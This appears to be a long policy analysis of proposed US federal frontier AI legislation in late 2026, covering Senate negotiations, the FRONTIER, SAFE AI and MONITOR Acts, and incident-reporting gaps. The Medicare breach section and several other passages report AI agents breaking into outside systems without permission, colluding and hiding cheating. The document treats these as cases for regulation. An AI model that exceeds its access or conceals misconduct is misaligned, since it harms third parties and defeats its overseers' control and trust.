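The three senators had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a summary by Newsquawk, a financial news service, of a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks of AI systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, which may explain both positions.

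Klobuchar said on July 30 that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026). On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week.

### The reported terms

The senators had published no text, so the terms come from unnamed Senate aides, a lobbyist and others familiar with the talks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported most of them for Reuters on September 11. Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added details three days later. The bill would apply only to the most capable models, and it had four main parts:

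- Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test the products.
- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe.
- The developer could challenge that decision in federal court.
- States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as the risk that someone uses a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

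The duty of care would fix a weakness in the state frontier laws, which let a company choose its own safety plan. If a company spends two days testing whether its model can help make a biological weapon and describes those tests accurately in its published documents, it has probably complied with California's law. Under a duty of care, the secretary could argue that two days of testing was not reasonable.

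However, Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The exact wording also matters. A duty based on goals would be easy to meet, because almost any company could show that it designed a model with the goal of preventing a catastrophe. A duty to take reasonable steps would depend on what the company had done.

The draft's power to block a release is stronger than anything in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government stop a release, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or how the courts would be involved. A company might lose months of sales to a mistaken decision if the government could block a model first and defend the decision later, but requiring the government to persuade a judge first might give the company time to release the model.

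The preemption clause would be far narrower than the moratorium Cruz had wanted, which covered nearly all state AI laws. It would probably still displace much of the three frontier laws, because they deal with the same risks. In its September 16 letter, the coalition that Americans for Responsible Innovation had joined asked senators to set minimum federal standards and let states add stricter rules. It warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards. Nobody could tell whether the Senate bill would do that without seeing what its duty of care required.

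### Who should run the tests

Cruz, Klobuchar and Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, described the bill's purpose differently. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted to require developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models". Cantwell said scientists at the national laboratories should test the most powerful models, and she included cyberattacks among the dangers.

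These positions would produce quite different laws. Under the reported terms, the secretary could send auditors to a company but might never do so. Klobuchar's version would require a company to cooperate with government experts, though it might still run most of the tests itself. Cantwell would have the national laboratories test every model in the top group.

Cantwell's approach has two advantages. The tests would not depend on a secretary's willingness to confront a company, and, as under S. 2938, the testers could draw on classified knowledge. But the testers belong to the Energy Department, so Congress would need to coordinate their work with that of CAISI, the Commerce unit that already tests models. CAISI lost its director, Chris Fall, in July after three months (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

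Cruz's emphasis on biological and nuclear threats is hard to justify after that summer. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a cyber incident, and on July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. A law limited to biological and nuclear weapons would have covered neither.

### The voluntary alternative

Trump thought the government already had adequate powers over technology companies. His administration had also set up a voluntary system for reviewing models, which companies might prefer to a statute because they could refuse to take part.

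The system grew out of work that began under Biden. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

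Trump was less sure, and on May 21 he canceled the signing of an executive order on model reviews, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead, according to Newsday. He signed a similar order on June 2 without a ceremony. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the signed order kept many features of the earlier version.

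Under the order, officials would write classified benchmarks for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer could ask whether its model was above the threshold. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they would choose together. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

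Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month, before the framework was ready. At the administration's request, the company limited the model to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI ran more tests. Lau and colleagues reported that a White House official later said the government had given no formal "green light" and that "no such permission is required or granted".

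According to Forlini (2026), the White House finished the framework in August but did not plan to publish it, so only the companies it briefed would know the details. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with advanced hacking abilities. Models with downloadable weights were exempt, however capable, even if they came from China. This is a serious gap because an open release can't be undone.

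| | Who would test | Compulsory for the developer? | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Federal agencies | No | Cyberattacks |
| Reported Senate terms | Government auditors, if the secretary sent them | Apparently | Catastrophic risks, including nuclear and biological weapons |
| Klobuchar | Developers and government experts | Yes | "The greatest risks" |
| Cantwell | National laboratories | Yes | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons |

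A voluntary system has some advantages. Officials can update the benchmarks as models improve. The administration also set the system up in about two months, while Congress had spent three years without passing a law. Keeping the tests secret may also keep useful information from attackers.

But the system was less voluntary than it looked. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department lifted the controls at the end of June but "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A company that refused a review would have to consider that Commerce might restrict its models too. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote that such actions "raised serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect".

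The Senate bill could have helped with that problem by giving companies a clear right to go to court, and it might have outlasted a change of president. The administration seems to have recognized some of the weaknesses, since Bloomberg reported in July that it was considering a regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers under government supervision.

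### Warnings and refusals in September

Pressure on Congress came partly from inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition for an international effort to build tools that could slow automated AI development if necessary. They did not call for an immediate pause. In August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that reviewed the Hugging Face attack, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had worked together over seven days and hidden some of their cheating.

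Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in September. According to Reuters, one of his reasons was that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. On September 14, AI-related stocks fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development.

LaCasse (2026), citing Semafor's sources, wrote that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the Senate bill. The resignation probably made the talks more urgent, but the senators had nearly reached a deal in July, well before he resigned.

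Thune argued that Congress should act because it could guard against the most serious threats and still let the country "stay ahead in the AI race". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who gave more weight to the drawbacks of regulation, told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after the election, according to Solender. Johnson's argument is a reason to reject a burdensome bill, but it doesn't explain why the House couldn't consider a lighter one.

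In a post on September 14, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said that China would do nothing to hold back AI, and that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States.

Trump's first point is a fair reason to ask about the executives' motives, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the danger. The Google example concerns building permits, which the reported Senate terms would not affect. His claim that existing powers are adequate is also doubtful. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and no federal AI law required OpenAI to report the incident.

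### The talks stall

Thune could give the bill time on the Senate floor, which few AI bills get. But he needed Democratic votes to reach 60, and Rozen thought Trump's comments suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. As of September 11, the Senate also expected to meet for only three weeks before the November 3 election, and the House for only one.

*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators also disagreed about how far the bill should go, but still called it the most likely route to a law that year. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he said, so any markup would have to wait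 for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

Cantwell later published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. No text or markup of the three senators' bill seems to have appeared by December 6, 2026. The talks may also lose their main Democrat, Klobuchar, whom Bloomberg Government's *Senate’s Tech Policy Heavyweights Eye Exit, Signaling New Era* (2026) listed in June among senators retiring or seeking other office.

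## Plans for the new Congress after the November 2026 election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3, 2026, and will take control on January 3, 2027. In a November 19 letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that the party "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate, after wins in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, named AI safety as one of three priorities for the new majority.

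Democrats will choose the committee chairs and control the floor in both chambers, which will let them bring AI bills to a vote. Maria Cantwell, who wants the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

It is less clear that AI helped Democrats win. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But people who tell a pollster they want a slowdown may still base their vote on prices or on Trump.

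### What the outgoing Congress can still pass

Republicans control both chambers until January 3, but they have little time. The FRONTIER Act has not had a markup, and Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz have not published their bill. The eleven AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer have a better chance because they need only floor time in the House, but they would still have to pass the Senate.

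Disputed AI measures have the best chance of passing as part of the defense authorization act, because Congress usually finishes it in December. Members can also use the act to limit AI chip exports, as they tried to do in 2025. The Senate's version that year included the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China, but negotiators removed it from the final act.

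Chip limits may be easier to defend this time. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion, Hashim and colleagues reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, leaving Congress just over two weeks to turn anything he says into law.

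The president's veto power makes the real deadline even earlier. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress has adjourned for good by then, an unsigned bill does not become law, and Congress cannot override the veto. Trump could therefore block a bill that reached him after about December 22 by not signing it.

The election has also given Republicans who want preemption more reason to accept federal duties now, because Democrats will write the first draft of a bill in January. Democrats can wait until then, so they have less reason to give up state laws in December. A deal on frontier models therefore looks unlikely before the new Congress convenes.

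### Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act

On November 19, Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her July bill would have blocked state rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. The biggest change in the new version is that it sets a federal minimum, so states could keep stricter rules and add new ones.

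| | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter state rules for frontier developers | Mostly blocked | Allowed |
| A developer that won't fix weak safeguards | No clear penalty | Government can issue a corrective order |
| Who picks the outside evaluator | The developer | The government can assign one |
| Head of the federal office | Appointed by the commerce secretary | Confirmed by the Senate |
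| Incidents developers must report | Four kinds | A wider range |

The floor solves the timing problem in the July bill, which would have blocked state rules before the federal ones were ready. Under the revision, California could keep enforcing SB 53 while the federal office hired its staff. Developers would have to follow both state and federal rules, but the extra work might be modest, since New York and Illinois already provide for equivalent federal rules.

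The largest gap in the July bill was probably that it let a very large developer ignore the findings of its independent verification organization (IVO). Corrective orders close that gap by letting the government require a fix without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent.

Having the government assign evaluators addresses the complaint that developers would hire their own. The revision also guarantees evaluators access, since a developer could otherwise withhold information from an evaluator it didn't want. But government assignment gives officials influence over who evaluates which company, and an administration could send a friendly evaluator to a company it likes or a hostile one to a company it doesn't.

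Senate confirmation offers some protection against that. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary would have appointed the under secretary who ran the system, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The revision puts a confirmed official in charge of a new Office of AI Security. Democratic senators could then reject a nominee who seemed unwilling to enforce the law. But they couldn't make Trump nominate anyone, and the office might spend months under an acting head.

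Wider incident reporting would give the government more warnings, but it could also produce too many trivial reports, a risk the sponsors had removed after their June draft. The value of the wider duty depends on whether the text separates serious failures from minor ones.

Hashim and colleagues found that, even with these changes, the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main frontier AI bills now before Congress, because it has no binding federal safety standards. A developer would still write its own framework, but outsiders would have more power to challenge it.

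Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, has not signed on. Trahan has said the two are still talking. The change on state law is probably the main obstacle, given how much Obernolte wanted preemption. Trahan needed a Republican partner while Republicans controlled the House. From January, she will need Democratic leaders more, and several of them disliked the original deal.

### The SAFE AI Act

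Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published the outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, on the same day as Trahan's summary. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency for frontier developers, with strong government oversight and due process for the companies. Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government would have an emergency power to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger".

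Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it would leave room "for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Her support shows that at least one House Republican will back federal duties without asking for preemption in return.

The sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues called it the strongest of the new bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

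Testing before internal use would fill a gap in both S. 5616 and S. 2938, which let a company use a dangerous model freely within the company. It would also require many evaluators. If five companies each needed ten, at $300,000 a year per evaluator for pay and equipment, the total would be $15 million a year, about CAISI's entire current budget. Without a large increase in funding, either there would be too few evaluators to check much, or companies would have to delay releases while waiting for an evaluation.

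The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that incident. Under the draft, Hugging Face would apparently have a claim against OpenAI for its losses. The testing rule might have helped less, because the models attacked during an evaluation, which might not count as internal deployment.

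#### Limits on the pace of development

None of the earlier frontier bills directly addressed how fast a company may improve its models. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a company to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

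These powers target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. The worry is that people could lose the ability to check each step. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider a ban, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wants to prohibit the kind that could let AI agents evade human controls.

To write a ban into statute, Congress would have to decide how much automation is too much, which is hard when AI already helps with much of the work. The SAFE AI Act leaves that decision to CAISI, which could change the limit as the technology changed. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because officials can count chips and training operations but may disagree about how much better a model has become. The weakness of this approach is that CAISI could set no limit. CAISI reports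 to the commerce secretary, and Trump is wary of slowing American companies.

Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, most of the duties would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. Hashim and colleagues considered this delay the draft's biggest problem. The delay would be less harmful than in the July FRONTIER Act because the draft's federal floor would leave state laws in force. However, those laws don't provide for government testing.

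#### Schiff's licensing bill

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, has introduced the MONITOR Act, which goes further on permission to release a model:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) |
| Who evaluates models | IVOs | Government evaluators | IVOs |
| Government's control over release | Can block a dangerous model | Sets safety standards and can block a model | Must approve each advanced model first |
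| Stronger state laws | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Schiff has returned to the licensing idea that Romney's group dropped from its bill in 2024. Hashim and colleagues said the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The administration's reviews are officially voluntary, but if companies wait for approval anyway, a license would mostly add written criteria and a legal process. It would also make the reviews harder for a later administration to stop.

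Schiff will have to reintroduce his bill in January, when the current Congress's bills expire. The SAFE AI Act will not expire with them if it is still a discussion draft. Beyer said its sponsors were still asking experts for advice and working with the committees that would handle it.

### A new committee, and the contest for majority leader

Senate Democrats are also divided over who should write the law. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a debate about the quickest way to set up guardrails. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider a select committee on AI, with its own power and resources, to work alongside the existing committees. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reported that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, prefers a joint committee with members from both parties and both chambers.

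The Senate can create a select committee on its own. A joint committee needs the House to agree, but it might help the two chambers settle their differences earlier. The influence of either kind would depend mainly on whether it could send bills to the floor. Schumer's four-member group in 2023 could not, and it ended by asking the regular committees to act. A new committee with no more power would probably produce another report. One that could write bills would take work from the new chairs of committees such as Commerce and Judiciary, who would probably resist.

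The 2024 House task force needed ten months to publish its recommendations. If a new committee took as long, it would finish near the end of 2027, almost halfway through the new Congress. Van Hollen's plan partly avoids this delay by moving existing bipartisan bills first, while the joint committee works on a long-term framework. He would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own scientific advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

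The bills he wants to move first would require independent evaluations of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. His list also covers export controls, data center costs, the AI industry's finances, and an antitrust bill on large online platforms. That is a wide agenda for a first step, though he could pass the parts separately.

Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs and would be ready in January with "comprehensive legislation" on national security, workers and consumers. Schumer made a similar promise in June 2023, and he is again relying on the chairs to write the bills. Unlike in 2023, Democrats have several detailed texts to start from. They also have a larger Senate majority than they did then, but the president is no longer a Democrat.

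Van Hollen entered the race on November 12 and made AI a central part of it at a news conference on November 19, where he said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he wants to change the chamber's procedures so that bills opposed by powerful companies can't wait indefinitely for a vote.

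The contest was still open on November 23. A public tally called The 29th Vote listed 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three against Schumer but not committed to another candidate, and about 31 undecided or unclear. Neither candidate had the 29 votes needed to win if all 56 took part. Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Elissa Slotkin had backed Van Hollen, though not necessarily because of AI. Sanders said the American people had voted for change.

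### How many Republican votes a bill would need

If Democrats do hold 56 Senate seats and stay united, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes, so they would need 11. Each seat below 56 adds one to both numbers. In the House, Democrats can pass a bill alone, but an override takes 290 votes if all 435 members vote, and the number of Republicans they need depends on the size of their majority:

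| Democratic seats | Republicans needed to pass a bill | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Senate: 56 | 4 | 11 |
| Senate: 55 | 5 | 12 |
| Senate: 54 | 6 | 13 |
| House: 218, the smallest majority | 0 | 72 |
| House: 235 | 0 | 55 |
| House: 250 | 0 | 40 |

Democrats could realistically aim for the votes of four Republican senators. Josh Hawley has sponsored mandatory federal testing, Jerry Moran joined Romney's bill, and Thune and Cruz spent the summer negotiating a duty of care for developers. None of the four had to defend his seat in 2026. But Thune and Cruz were negotiating a bill that would preempt state laws, so they might not vote for a federal floor. Democrats would then need votes from other Republicans who care more about state powers than about a single national rule. The 2025 revolt against the moratorium suggests that some exist, though opposing a ban on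 state laws is easier than voting for new federal ones.

Senate Democrats could also end or narrow the filibuster. This takes a majority vote, and Democrats would need 51 of their own members because Vice President Vance would break a tie against them. Doing so would remove the need for four Republican votes, but the president could still veto a bill.

Trump's position therefore matters more than the filibuster. He has not promised to sign any of the three new bills. All leave out the preemption he has asked for and would add powers he said in September the government didn't need.

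The Trump administration's actions are closer to the bills than Trump's statements are. The White House's SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the companies comply, a law requiring outside audits would require little more of them than the White House already does. Trump might accept such a law, perhaps with limited preemption of state audit rules, more readily than the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development. Democrats would then have to choose between a weaker law in 2027 and a stronger bill that he would veto.

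## Narrow duties and comprehensive statutes compared

The federal proposals differ most in who judges a model's safety and in what the government can do when the judgment is bad:

| Proposal | What it covers | Main duties | Who checks | Can the government stop a model? | Penalties | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, Thune and Klobuchar (2023) | AI used for decisions such as hiring, credit and running critical infrastructure | Reports, risk assessments, self-certification | The company, then the Commerce Department | Only after an intentional violation | Up to $300,000 or twice the product's value | Kept |
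| S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Federal testing before release | Energy Department | Not because of a test result | At least $1 million a day | Kept |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Blackburn (2026) | AI developers, online platforms, some employers | Duty of care, rules on children and copyright, job-loss reports | Outside auditors, Energy Department, courts | Unclear | Damages in private lawsuits, fines for some chatbots | Some replaced |
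| Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan (June 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations; also layoffs, research and cybersecurity | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, layoff notices | Licensed IVOs | No | Up to $1 million a day | Rules on developing models blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan (July 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Auditors, and IVOs for the largest developers | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Most frontier safety rules blocked; kept in Trahan's November revision |
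| Senate leaders' reported terms (September 2026) | The most capable models | Duty of care | Government auditors, if the secretary sends them | Yes | Not reported | Rules on certain catastrophic risks blocked |
| SAFE AI Act, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer (December 2026) | Frontier models | Safety frameworks, incident reports, testing before internal use | Government evaluators | Yes | Civil penalties | Stricter rules kept |

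Most of the proposals for frontier models use the same computation threshold. The three House proposals also all include safety frameworks and incident reports, which their sponsors took largely from the state laws. But under the Great American AI Act, a company could still release its model after an auditor found its safeguards inadequate, while under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could block the release.

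A bill with a narrow scope can therefore still be strict. The SAFE AI Act covers far fewer subjects than the Great American AI Act but would regulate frontier developers much more strictly.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how the proposals would differ in practice. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

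The agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not tell Services Australia until September 10, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on September 11. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

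OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before sharing findings, but later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post summarizing the company's account. OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on October 6.

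Services Australia waited 83 days for the email. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, and 29 passed afterward. A deadline for incident reports could have shortened only the second period, because such deadlines run from when a company learns what happened. To shorten the first period, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents properly.

### Would OpenAI have had to report it?

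Suppose each bill had been law in June, the agent ran on a frontier model, and OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12.

| Law or bill | Reportable? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, already in force | Apparently not, because nobody was hurt | – | – |
| S. 3312 | No, because the agent was not making one of the listed decisions | – | – |
| S. 2938 | No, because it has no duty to report incidents | – | – |
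| Great American AI Act | Probably | CAISI | August 27 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably, as a loss of control | Under secretary of commerce | August 15 |
| SAFE AI Act | Depends on how it defines an incident | Federal government | Unclear |

The Senate leaders' reported terms include no duty to report incidents. Blackburn's duty of care protects a developer's users, so it would not seem to cover Services Australia, which was not using OpenAI's agent.

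The draft by Obernolte and Trahan is the most likely to cover the breach because it lists both "loss of control" and "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The second phrase does not clearly fit, because OpenAI could argue that an internal agent without the usual safeguards had few measures that could fail. The government could reply that whatever was supposed to keep the agent out of other people's computers had plainly failed. If OpenAI won that argument, a company with weak safeguards would have less to report than one with strong safeguards.

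The sponsors removed that phrase from the FRONTIER Act, so the answer under that bill depends on "loss of control", which it does not define. The other three kinds of incident don't seem to apply. Nobody gained access to the model's weights, the damage was far from catastrophic, and no evidence has emerged that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not lost control because the agent was still doing the research it had been told to do. The better reading is that a developer has lost control of an agent that breaks into a government server without permission, but a company's lawyers might not reach that conclusion within 72 hours.

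Congress could settle the question by adding one item to the list: a model gaining unauthorized access to someone else's computer system. That would cover the Medicare breach without covering every case of a user tricking a chatbot. Lori Trahan's office describes the under secretary's power to write rules as "narrow", so it is safer to put this item in the bill than to leave it to later rulemaking.

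The FRONTIER Act would also block state reporting rules that it does not replace. Section 9 of the July House text would stop states from requiring developers to report the "material failure of a safety mitigation", although the bill no longer requires such reports.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the office of Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, treats some dangerous abilities as reportable, including those that could help people make a biological or nuclear weapon they otherwise couldn't. This would warn the government before anything went wrong, but the developer would have to judge how dangerous its own model was, which is much harder than recognizing a break-in.

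The June draft and the FRONTIER Act also define a catastrophe differently. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft does not require the deaths or damage to come from a "single incident". The draft could therefore cover harm spread across several incidents, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

### What would have happened next

If OpenAI had reported the breach to the under secretary on the day it emailed Services Australia, it would have been 26 days late under the FRONTIER Act. The maximum fine for one continuing violation would have been $26 million. If the company had reported on time, it would have faced no penalty under the bill for the breach itself.

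The under secretary could have made OpenAI undergo an extra assessment if it counted as a very large developer and the IVO system was running. But the secretary could not easily have justified an emergency order, because the breach did not suggest that a catastrophe was imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, yet the government could "still only act on large events". Trahan's November revision would reduce this problem by letting the government issue corrective orders.

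Neither the June draft nor the July bill would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. OpenAI would have sent a confidential report to the Commerce Department, and Services Australia would have depended on American officials to pass it on. The omission is serious because the victim needs to fix its server before somebody else finds the same weakness. A duty to notify the owner of the affected system would add very little burden.

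In the Hugging Face case, the SAFE AI Act might have given the victim a claim for its losses, but its testing rule might not have applied. Better containment would have addressed the cause more directly. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, was already seeking language on containment after the attack. He also wanted a markup in September, which did not happen.

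### The case for narrow duties

Supporters of a narrow bill argue that Congress is more likely to agree on it. Events in 2026 partly support this view. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the Great American AI Act within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock, for example, strongly preferred the shorter FRONTIER Act. But its sponsors had also narrowed preemption and tightened the duties, so the shorter length was not the only improvement. Neither bill has had a markup.

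A narrow bill also burdens few companies. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Only companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI in three years need a safety framework or an auditor. By contrast, a law on hiring software could affect any employer that uses such software, including many with no lawyers on staff.

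*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warned that governments can use a lack of evidence as an excuse for doing nothing, and recommended that early rules help produce the evidence. Incident reports do this well. If Congress knew how often agents broke into other computers and which controls had failed, it could write much better rules on containment. It now learns about these events mainly when a company decides to disclose them.

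### The case for a comprehensive statute

Opponents reply that a narrow bill does nothing for most of the people AI already harms, whom civil rights advocates such as Alejandra Montoya-Boyer worry about. A safety plan about biological weapons doesn't help a rejected job applicant. The House task force answered that discrimination is already illegal, but an applicant who doesn't know that a program rejected her is unlikely to sue.

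This is a good reason to pass laws on hiring and housing, but not necessarily to put them in the same statute as rules for frontier models. Even a broad bill may miss these harms. The Great American AI Act leaves most companies that use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The bill would give the applicant no new protection.

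The critics are also right that an audit without standards proves little. If a company's framework didn't address internet access during training, its auditor could report full compliance even if an AI agent had used that access to break into a hospital's computer systems. King, who supports the FRONTIER Act, made the same point about compliance audits. But Congress can fix this without a comprehensive statute. The SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards but cover only frontier models.

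The hardest objection to answer is that a narrow law may keep Congress from passing a broader one later. Congress passed a privacy law for children under 13 in 1998 and still has not passed a general one for adults. The children's law may not be the reason, since disputes over preemption and private lawsuits would have made a general law difficult to pass anyway. Subramanyam has called the FRONTIER Act only a first step, but Congress would not be obliged to follow it with a broader law.

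How much a narrow law would hinder a comprehensive one depends on whether it preempts state laws. AI companies want relief from those laws, and Congress can get them to accept other rules in return. If Congress trades that relief for a few transparency duties, it will have less to offer when it wants rules on work or consumer harm. The July FRONTIER Act would have permanently granted part of that relief. Trahan's November revision would not, so supporters of a comprehensive statute have much less to lose from it.

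### Computation thresholds and more efficient training

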